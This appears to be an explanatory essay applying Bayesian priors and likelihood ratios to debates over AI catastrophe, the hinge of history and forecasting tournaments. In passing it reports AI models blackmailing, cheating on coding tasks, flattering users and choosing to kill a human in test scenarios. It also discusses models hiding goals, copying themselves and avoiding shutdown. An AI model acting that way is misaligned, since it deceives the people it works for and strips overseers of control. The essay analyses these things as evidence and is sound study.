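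For an event whose rate is unknown, Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, a case of the rule that Price applied to his solid of unknown construction. Under this rule, an event that hasn't happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Our species is about 2,000 centuries old, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 of the event happening this century. Ord preferred to measure history in lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%. He slightly favoured a different assumption about the unknown rate, which halves the chance to 2.5%.

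MacAskill objected that, by Ord's rule, the first person who ever lived should have expected a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. In a population of three, the rule gives the first, second and third person chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to only 3/4, but they should add up to 1, since one of the three has to be the most influential. The result also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution.

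Ord replied that he wouldn't apply the rule to strength when the total population is known, because one strong person doesn't prevent another. The sum of 3/4 isn't a problem for extinction or lock-in, since the remaining quarter is the chance that the event hasn't happened yet. But MacAskill was right that Ord had changed the proposition. A lock-in could happen this century without anyone being able to influence it, so 5% is a prior for a decisive event and not quite for an influential time.

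Ord also argued that someone who can't choose between the two priors should mix them. Giving his 5% a weight of only one-fifth makes the probability at least 1%, however low MacAskill's prior is. MacAskill agreed that this uncertainty would outweigh his own choice of prior. But Ord admitted that his rule gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of reaching the present without a decisive event. MacAskill suggested that this should shift people strongly towards priors with a very low rate of decisive events per century, and Ord accepted that this shift might weaken or remove his point about mixing.

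An even prior also fits the past badly. One commenter pointed out that spreading the probability evenly over all the time available would have made it extremely unlikely that humans would reach the Moon in their first million years. Another replied that priors like Ord's make it too unlikely that such events would take as long as they did.

The researcher Carl Shulman gave another reason to favour early times: each person's share of influence shrinks as the population grows. MacAskill called this comment "really important" and said he should have included its points. But Shulman's reasoning doesn't single out the present. He thought 1960 might well have been a better time for one person to reduce long-term risks, because hardly anyone else was trying.

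### How strong is the evidence from living early?

MacAskill prefers to treat our early position as evidence rather than build it into the prior, though he doubts the choice matters much. The evidence is very strong. Suppose a trillion trillion people will ever live. About 100 billion have lived so far, so a random person has a one in ten trillion chance of being among them. If just 1% of the million most influential people are among those 100 billion, the likelihood ratio is about 100 billion, which raises the probability from a prior of 10⁻¹⁸ to one in ten million.

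The size of the future cancels out, as the number of tickets did in Price's lottery. The remaining improbability comes mainly from how few people are among the most influential. Even if all million of them lived this early, a random person among the first 100 billion would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. An educated person in a rich country can reasonably claim a higher chance, because most of those 100 billion had no means of affecting the distant future.

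With self-sampling alone, our early position in history would also be evidence that few people will follow us, an inference known as the doomsday argument. MacAskill avoids it by giving possible worlds with more people a proportionally higher prior.

He considers rapid economic growth the best evidence for the hinge. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10¹⁹ times its present size *for every atom in the galaxy*, so fast growth can occupy only a small part of a long history. Suppose civilisation lasts 10 million centuries, of which 100 have fast growth, and there is a 10% chance that the most influential century is one of those 100. Living amid fast growth then has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000:

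0.1 / (100 / 10,000,000) = 10,000

This raises the probability for the present century from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 10, the remaining arguments would need a likelihood ratio of about 110, which is demanding, but much less so than 10 million. A ratio of 110 is slightly above the cap of 100 that follows from MacAskill's error rate, and even a ratio of 100 would partly count growth twice, because rapid change is one reason a century seems decisive.

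MacAskill's final estimate in the post was 0.1% to 1%, which he called "very made-up". In the chapter, he concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. But growth doesn't show that they are alive now, and people today could still save resources for them.

### Has influence been increasing?

MacAskill says his second argument works whatever the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and held moral views that we now deplore. Such a person would have done better to pass resources on to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. Since knowledge is still growing, we should expect our successors to be more influential than we are.

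Mogensen points out that this argument implies that we are more influential than everyone who lived before us, which is itself very improbable under self-sampling. MacAskill nevertheless accepts that claim on ordinary historical evidence. He also says little about whether influence rose from one earlier period to the next, so his evidence for a trend comes mostly from comparing earlier periods with the present.

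The distinction between spending and investing is also hard to draw. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count spreading lasting values as direct spending. If investment meant using resources for the sake of the distant future, all the work he has in mind would be investment, and there would be no choice to make between the two.

Mogensen's most damaging objection is that a rise in the value of direct spending doesn't show that people should invest instead. Suppose the value of investing had risen too, and the two had always been equal. The trend would then suggest they are equal today, which gives no reason to prefer investing. MacAskill would have to show how the difference between them has changed, and his historical examples don't do that.

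### What MacAskill thinks now

In a January 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, MacAskill still called the hinge-of-history hypothesis "a very extraordinary claim". He also said he had combined two questions that he would now separate: whether one short period decides almost everything, and when resources do the most good.

By 2025 he had changed his mind about the evidence. He told 80,000 Hours that since 2017 he had been informally comparing predictions that broad trends would continue with predictions based on a detailed understanding of what drives them. He judged that the second kind had done better on the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far stronger, and called the next five or ten years "a special time" because investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one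 only once.

His work has changed accordingly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss a century of progress compressed into a decade, and list AI takeover and the lock-in of values among the challenges it could bring. Wiblin (2026) reports in the introduction to another interview that MacAskill had spent the previous year on proposals for a safe transition to superintelligence.

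His earlier argument relied on people's poor record of judging such matters, so his comparison of the two methods bears on it. A better record makes it less likely that this century seems decisive only because of a mistake. However, he kept no formal score and acknowledged that many of the best forecasters did not share his new views. Correctly predicting a pandemic or the growth of solar power is also only weak evidence that someone can compare this century with those a million years away.

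How much the new evidence should change anyone's mind still depends on the prior. In the table, the new evidence has an assumed likelihood ratio of 100, excluding anything already counted in the prior. Ord's figures are used as priors for this being the most influential century, which is slightly generous to the claim.

| How the prior is spread | Prior for this century | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
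| Evenly over 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Ord's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| 10% shared among 100 centuries of fast growth | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Ord's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 84% |

All four calculations use Bayes' rule and the same new evidence. A reader who spreads the prior evenly over a long future still finds the claim extraordinary, while one who follows Ord and counts lives finds it probable.

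## Can the maxim say which claim about advanced AI is the extraordinary one?

The choice of prior also divides people who argue about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it will if anyone builds a *superintelligence*, an AI smarter than humans at everything, using methods like today's. Several critics call this claim extraordinary, while other people think the extraordinary claim is that humans could build such an AI and survive.

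### The maxim on both sides

In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review for the magazine Reason, Neil Chilson (2026) writes that the book's thesis "requires extraordinary evidence" and that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises instead. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, similarly argue that the book's evidence for "an extreme thesis" is very weak. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics think their work will destroy the world.

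In *Epistemics* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad made a broader complaint about effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible. Many of them think humanity now faces a very high risk of extinction, that this risk may soon fall sharply, and that AI will advance very fast. Thorstad says that most observers find these claims extraordinary, and that it therefore isn't enough to show that they are possible or that a few considerations support them.

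In a later discussion, a commenter replied that the implausible claims were Thorstad's own. For example, Thorstad seemed to think there was almost no chance of settlements in other star systems within two thousand years. The commenter could not imagine being so sure about the limits of technology, and thought that treating one's own prior as the default unfairly favored one's own side.

The post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that danger from AI is the ordinary claim and safety the extreme one. It bases this on five premises: AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give an AI human values, resources are finite, and nobody can stop an AI that is smarter than people. One commenter replied that everyone thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this standard nobody would consider their own claims extraordinary.

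People who fear AI also complain that many machine-learning researchers have an unstated prior. In their view, these researchers seldom have a worked-out reason to expect a good outcome, but assume one and wait for overwhelming evidence to the contrary.

Yudkowsky has objected to a version of the maxim from the software developer Hal Finney, whom Thorstad quotes. Finney took it to mean that people need strong justification for departing from the majority view. On that reading, a claim is extraordinary if few people believe it, which might not help the book's critics. Another commenter on the post about ordinary claims wrote that the average person already thinks AI is dangerous, which would make the optimist's view the unusual one.

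### Possible, probable or certain?

Some of these people are arguing about different claims. The post defends the claim that AI has the *potential* to do harm, while Chilson attacks the claim that superintelligent machines will *inevitably* kill everyone. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% probability could agree with both the post and Chilson.

Yudkowsky and Soares do make a very strong claim. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on their book's website, they write that they don't think any team could use modern methods to build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2025) suggests reading the book with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's rule in mind: when a distinguished elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but when he says it is impossible, he is probably wrong.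 The reviewer calls the first part of the book essential reading for anyone who isn't at least mildly worried about AI, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident in dismissing some ways of making AI safe.

Other reviewers also separate the parts of the argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us but criticizes the book for leaving other premises undefended. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the thesis unproven.

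Even when the claim is that a catastrophe "might" happen rather than that it "will", people still differ enormously about how probable it is. Below, "catastrophe" means that a superintelligence kills everyone, and its probability is conditional on someone building one.

### Two reference classes

Sceptics usually compare AI with earlier technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI alongside electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were "normal" in their sense. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. Barnett and colleagues point to cars and planes, which became much safer as engineers built new versions and fixed faults.

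Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare a superintelligence to a more capable opponent. Kraus quotes their comparison with the cavalry of 1825. The post about ordinary claims also notes that a slight advantage in intelligence was enough for humans to dominate the Earth.

Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord used, can produce opposite priors from these two classes. If a sceptic lists 100 major technologies, none of which killed everyone, the rule gives a catastrophe a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. If a pessimist lists 100 encounters in which a less capable agent lost to a more capable one, the rule gives 101/102, or about 99%.

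Both lists leave out important differences. Electricity has no goals, so its record may be a poor guide to a machine that does. In the other list, the losers seldom went extinct, and many animals still live alongside humans. Chilson also offers markets as an example that fits neither list well. They predict scarcity and steer resources, nobody fully understands or controls them, and they have made people richer.

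Someone who can't choose between the classes can mix them. If a superintelligence has a probability w of resembling the capable opponents in the ways that matter, the prior for a catastrophe is

**w × 99% + (1 − w) × 1%**

The prior is about 11% if w is 10%, and 50% if w is 50%. The two sides can then argue about w, which depends largely on whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Chilson thinks the book avoids that argument by defining intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it. On that definition, anything intelligent enough must try to shape the world. But a system can predict without steering. Google Maps, for example, predicts travel times but can't clear the traffic.

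### Two priors and two likelihood ratios

People also disagree about how strong the evidence from present AI systems is. Suppose one reader thinks this evidence is ten times as likely if a superintelligence would be catastrophic as if it would be safe, and another thinks it is half as likely if it would be catastrophic. The table combines these illustrative ratios with the two priors.

| Prior for catastrophe | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 1/2 |
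|---|---|---|
| 1%, from earlier technologies | 9% | 0.5% |
| 99%, from more capable agents | 99.9% | 98% |

Even if the two readers agreed on either ratio, their probabilities of catastrophe would still differ by at least 90 percentage points. To consider a catastrophe as likely as not, the sceptic would need evidence that favours catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of 99, and the pessimist would need evidence that favours safety by the same ratio. Each can correctly call the other's claim extraordinary, because the maxim doesn't determine which prior they should hold.

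### Do failed prophecies lower the prior?

Sceptics often add that people have predicted disaster many times before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a common pattern in how such fears spread, but treats that as separate from how plausible any particular fear is. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions Malthus's predictions about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The book under review gives leaded petrol and Chornobyl as examples of the opposite mistake, in which people played down a danger.

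Failed predictions mainly show how often people forecast disaster when none is coming, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If every generation produces prophets of doom whether or not it is in danger, the existence of such prophets today has a ratio close to 1, so their warnings barely raise the probability of a catastrophe, but they don't lower it either. The Guardian's reviewer similarly writes that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

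Past predictions of doom are relevant to today's fears about AI only if they were predictions of the same kind. Newell Street's *On AI Doom* accepts that we could largely ignore today's fears if every earlier generation had given good reasons to expect the end of the world, but questions whether they did. Malthus expected famine, not extinction. Y2K is also a poor example of a groundless fear, because programmers spent years fixing the fault before the date arrived.

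*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that only survivors can notice that a prophecy of extinction was wrong, which is the problem Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider safety argument. The same problem applies to the sceptic's list of 100 technologies that didn't kill everyone. It doesn't affect predictions of smaller disasters, because a famine or a computer failure would have left people to record it.

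### Which past regularity matters more?

Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* proposes a way of judging priors that doesn't rely on counting similar cases. A claim is extraordinary if it adds details that the evidence doesn't yet support, or if it conflicts with a deep generalisation about how the world works. Extreme consequences don't make a claim extraordinary, and neither does the burden of acting on it.

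Arbital's example is the claim that adding carbon dioxide to the air warms the planet, judged before looking at any temperature records. The claim might conflict with the observation that summers in a certain country have never been hotter than 30°C. But it follows from how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, and that regularity is more precise and closer to the cause. The country's summer temperatures depend on carbon dioxide, so the absorption rule should take precedence.

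This rules out a common reason for dismissing the book, that human extinction sounds too extreme. It doesn't settle which of the two priors is right, because people disagree about the deeper regularity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favored humans who had offspring, but nobody could easily have predicted from this that humans would love ice cream. They therefore expect training to produce goals that developers neither intended nor foresaw.

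Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which doesn't store what an animal learns during its life. *Gradient descent*, the method that trains AI models, adjusts the whole network directly. They think this is closer to how a child learns, and that upbringing is a good guide to values. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. If they are right, a safe AI would fit the deeper regularity that upbringing shapes values, and a catastrophe would be the exception. The maxim can't settle whether they are right, though evidence about how training shapes goals could.

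### Detailed stories

One part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. The story is very improbable, like any detailed forecast, including one in which scientists make AI safe. The book's thesis requires only that some story with the same ending come true.

The post about ordinary claims argues that sceptics imagine one scenario from a film and find it improbable, but that AI could ruin the world in a vast number of ways, any one of which would be enough.

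The number of scenarios someone can list still doesn't determine their total probability. In a lottery, some ticket has to win, but no rule says that some catastrophe must happen. Suppose there are 20 scenarios with a probability of 5% each. If they are independent, the probability that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

But suppose every scenario requires an AI to escape human control, and that this has a probability of only 5%. Then the scenarios' combined probability can't exceed 5%, however many anyone adds. Pessimists therefore need to show that the dangers are largely independent, or that any condition they share is probable.

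People sometimes try to avoid these arguments by starting with an even-handed prior. The result depends on how they divide the future into possible outcomes, as the table shows.

| Division | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% |
| AI kills everyone, AI rules but spares us, or humans keep control | 33% |
| A catastrophe needs four things to go wrong, each with an even chance | 6% |
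| Safety needs four things to go right, each with an even chance | 94% |

In the third row, the AI might have to acquire goals that conflict with ours, hide them, act on them and defeat every attempt to stop it. In the fourth, researchers might have to find a method for giving AI the right goals, every leading developer would have to use that method, it would have to keep working as AI improved, and nobody could remove it. Both lists seem reasonable, so someone who gives every step a 50% chance is choosing a prior when they choose a list.

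### What do misbehaving AI models show?

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, antisemitic outbursts and choosing to kill a human in an invented scenario. They say we should expect this behaviour if AI models have alien drives, but not if it is easy to make AI nice.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list supports human-like drives instead. Both sides may be right, because they are comparing different hypotheses. The misbehaviour could be much more probable under "alien drives" than under "easy to make nice", yet equally probable under "human-like drives". The list would then be strong evidence against "easy to make nice" without showing that AI models are alien. Human-like drives might not be safe in a superintelligence either.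 One commenter on their essay thought a superintelligent person could also cause disaster.

The two sides also disagree about what an AI's good behaviour shows. Barnett and colleagues observe that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendliness shows little, since companies train models until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting something, which is possible but unsupported by evidence.

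The comparison depends on a low prior, since people eat a colleague's cookies because poisoners are so rare. The cookies themselves hardly distinguish a kind colleague from a patient poisoner, who would also bring them. Nobody has a similar base rate for hidden goals in AI models.

Barnett and colleagues' stronger objection is that the theory is unfalsifiable. A theory that fits good and bad behaviour equally well gets no support from either, and if bad behaviour does support it, good behaviour must count against it. Suppose researchers try to provoke blackmail, and a model has a 90% chance of attempting it if its drives are dangerous and a 60% chance if they aren't. Blackmail then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of dangerous drives. If the model doesn't attempt it, the ratio is 10% divided by 40%, or 1/4.

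A hacking incident in the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is open to the same two readings. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames reckless engineering, saying that OpenAI took AI agents of a common type, gave them dangerous features and removed restrictions. Someone who fears AI could see an early sign of machines acting beyond human control. Both would expect trouble from agents set up that way, so the incident alone is weak evidence for one reading over the other. Knowing whether the agents had ignored clear instructions would be more informative. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has investigated their behaviour and reasoning.

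### Fast progress, slow institutions

METR also measures the *time horizons* of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model can complete half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that the AI abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people often share METR's results to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale measures AI capability as a thermometer measures heat, so a trend in one measure may misrepresent the trend in capability. Even without that problem, the results favour the pessimists only over people who had expected slow progress.

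In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and do not expect slow progress, but they think that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They contrast this with the view that a superintelligence will remove these limits.

Suppose METR's results had a probability of 90% if the obstacles-swept-away view were right, 80% if Kapoor and colleagues' view were right, and 5% if AI were about to stall. The results would then favour the first view over stalling by 18 to 1, but over Kapoor and colleagues' view by only 1.1 to 1. As with Mrs Stewart's card guesses, evidence that rules out one explanation can barely change the relative odds of two others.

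Other observations could separate them better:

- **Medicine.** Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, repeats an example in which AI speeds up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If that continued for a decade, it would favour Kapoor and colleagues. If new drugs soon reached patients several times as fast, it would favour their rivals.
- **AI research.** If AI did most of the work of improving AI and progress kept accelerating, that would count against lasting bottlenecks in research. If progress stayed steady because experiments or computer chips were scarce, it would count in favour of them.
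- **The wider economy.** Productivity could jump within a year or two of each advance in AI, or lag many years behind, as the idea of slow organisational change would suggest.

These observations are relevant to how quickly AI will change society, but a slow change could still end badly. Whether safety methods keep working as models improve would be better evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues say that developers made each generation of language models more controllable by finding problems and fixing them. Their view would gain support if the same fixes kept working on much more capable models, while Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if methods that had worked well repeatedly failed on the next generation.

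Yudkowsky and Soares think no such test can be conclusive, because developers can test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between these two kinds of AI is so sharp. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. In their view, systems of intermediate power would resist control in some circumstances and fail in others, so people could learn from them. People can watch for whether that happens, but the result would be strong evidence only if both sides said beforehand what they expected to see.

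### Who has to prove what?

People often move from "your claim is improbable" to "the burden of proof is on you", but a burden of proof is a rule about what to do while the matter is undecided, not a judgement about probability. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove its case because punishing an innocent person is so bad, not because defendants are seldom guilty.

High stakes can justify checking even an ordinary claim. Arbital gives the example of a San Francisco home buyer who pays to have the seller's title checked. The seller's claim to own the house is ordinary, but a mistake could cost millions of dollars.

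Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A planner who wants a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected number of drivers, but one who wants a cautious design assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. By the same reasoning, a person can expect AI to have modest effects and still want developers to prepare for much larger ones.

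According to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a write-up of a debate, the physicist Max Tegmark wants developers to show that their systems won't escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop AI research, restrict ownership of the most advanced chips and, if necessary, bomb rogue data centres. Chilson thinks this would put the world on a permanent war footing and give up great benefits to health and productivity.

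A simple rule shows how costs enter the decision. A precaution is worth taking if

**probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the precaution**

If safety tests would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe and cost one ten-thousandth as much as the catastrophe itself, they are worthwhile when its probability is above 0.1%. If a worldwide ban would remove all the risk but cost a twentieth as much as the catastrophe, it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 5%. The sceptic with a prior of 1% should therefore support the tests and oppose the ban, while the pessimist should support both, so they can agree on the tests even though they disagree about which claim is extraordinary.

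If the loss includes all future generations, even a tiny probability could justify almost any precaution, as with the stranger in *Pascal's Muggle*. Some people who want more work on AI safety argue that a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify it. That may be true, but the size of the disaster is no evidence that its probability is 1%. Thorstad is right to ask for a reason for the estimate, and anyone who says the probability is close to zero should give one too.

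## What happened when forecasters tried to settle their disagreement about AI catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagree about the risk from AI to spend months going through each other's reasons. The first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

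The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, so on long-range questions participants earned rewards for predicting one another's forecasts.

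The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The expert's odds were about eight times higher, a difference of about three bits. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. Neither group persuaded the other much, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

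Critics of the tournament said this was because many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other subjects. The institute therefore ran a second study, which dealt only with AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Both groups read background material, debated on a forum and held moderated video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

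The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so deep that civilisation would not recover for a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. On the logarithmic scale, the gap narrowed from 8.4 bits to 7.7.

Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

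Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, they gave much the same lists. The groups also disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity were still 1% and 32%.

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed so strongly, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The study is more useful as a test of how extended discussion affects an existing gap.

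### The search for a crux

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, most of them about events that could happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of a catastrophe if it happened.

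These answers have to fit together. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event, then

**P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not-C) × P(U | not-C)**

A person's present forecast is therefore the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is, so someone who expects to be persuaded should already have changed their forecast. For example, a sceptic who puts the catastrophe at 0.1% can't see more than a 10% chance of news that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

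The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
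| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to controlling AI's goals | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

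The first crux, which asked whether METR or a similar organisation would find these abilities in AI models, was the best for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic, Blake, and a concerned participant, Yael, who started at 0.2% and 22.9%. If testers found the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%. If they didn't, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Averaged over both outcomes, the answer would close about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point.

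A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart in percentage points. Most of the expected narrowing of their disagreement comes from the possibility that testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. They also disagree about how strong the evidence would be. Their answers imply that a positive finding has a likelihood ratio in favour of catastrophe of about 1.5 for Yael and 1.1 for Blake.

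The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, moving from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a ratio of about 10. That is a large change, but the sceptic would need a ratio of more than 300 to reach the median concerned participant's starting point.

The answers to some questions would be expected to widen the gap. If the named safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but most sceptics would not change their forecasts, because they didn't trust those researchers' reasoning. Each group said it would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds.

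On one question, participants couldn't agree whether the evidence should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Ten said that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

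The last question in the table covered some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve one than the concerned group did, but neither group expected to learn much from a solution. Even an astonishing achievement can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 if both sides think it is about equally likely whether or not AI will kill everyone.

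### Which outcome needs explaining?

Both groups accepted the maxim, but Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. One group thought it was the claim that AI will kill everybody, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was the claim that humans will go on living alongside something smarter than they are.

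A concerned participant called Teshi named the two ways of thinking. Sceptics reasoned by "default-success". They listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, which gave a very small number. Teshi's own group reasoned by "default-failure", listing what would have to go right for humanity to survive. As with the even-handed priors in the last section, the choice of list largely determined the estimate.

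The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theories with many steps that nobody had tested. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction, and they were more willing to follow a theoretical argument to its conclusion. Both sides knew that their preferred method sometimes fails.

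The two groups were closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in well-being.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
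|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up. Part of the agreement comes from counting outcomes much milder than extinction. But the table also shows that many sceptics expected serious trouble from AI eventually and mainly doubted that it would come this century. Several of them said even a 1% risk was high. Their dispute with the concerned group makes no difference to the case for a policy that would be worthwhile at a 1% risk.

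Rosenberg and colleagues observe that the participants started with different priors and then received little new evidence about AI, only comments and conversation. A Bayesian would expect their views to change little, since after eight weeks they knew each other's arguments and still doubted each other's judgement. But the result doesn't show that all 22 were reasoning well. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far personality, professional training and social pressure shaped the participants' views.

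### How the early forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 resolved questions out of 172, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on these questions.

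Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median superforecaster predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to a Longterm Wiki summary, superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%.

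These results slightly favour the experts' picture of AI progress. Treating each group's average as the probability of the outcome under that group's picture gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Multiplying that ratio by itself for every AI question would be a mistake, because the outcomes share one cause, unexpectedly fast progress.

They are even weaker evidence about extinction. In the second study, sceptics and concerned participants already agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and few of the questions about AI's abilities turned out to be good cruxes. A superforecaster can accept that their Olympiad forecast was wrong by ten years and still think that killing everyone would be very hard.

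In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a continuing panel of 339 experts, which it surveys roughly every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the difference between them.

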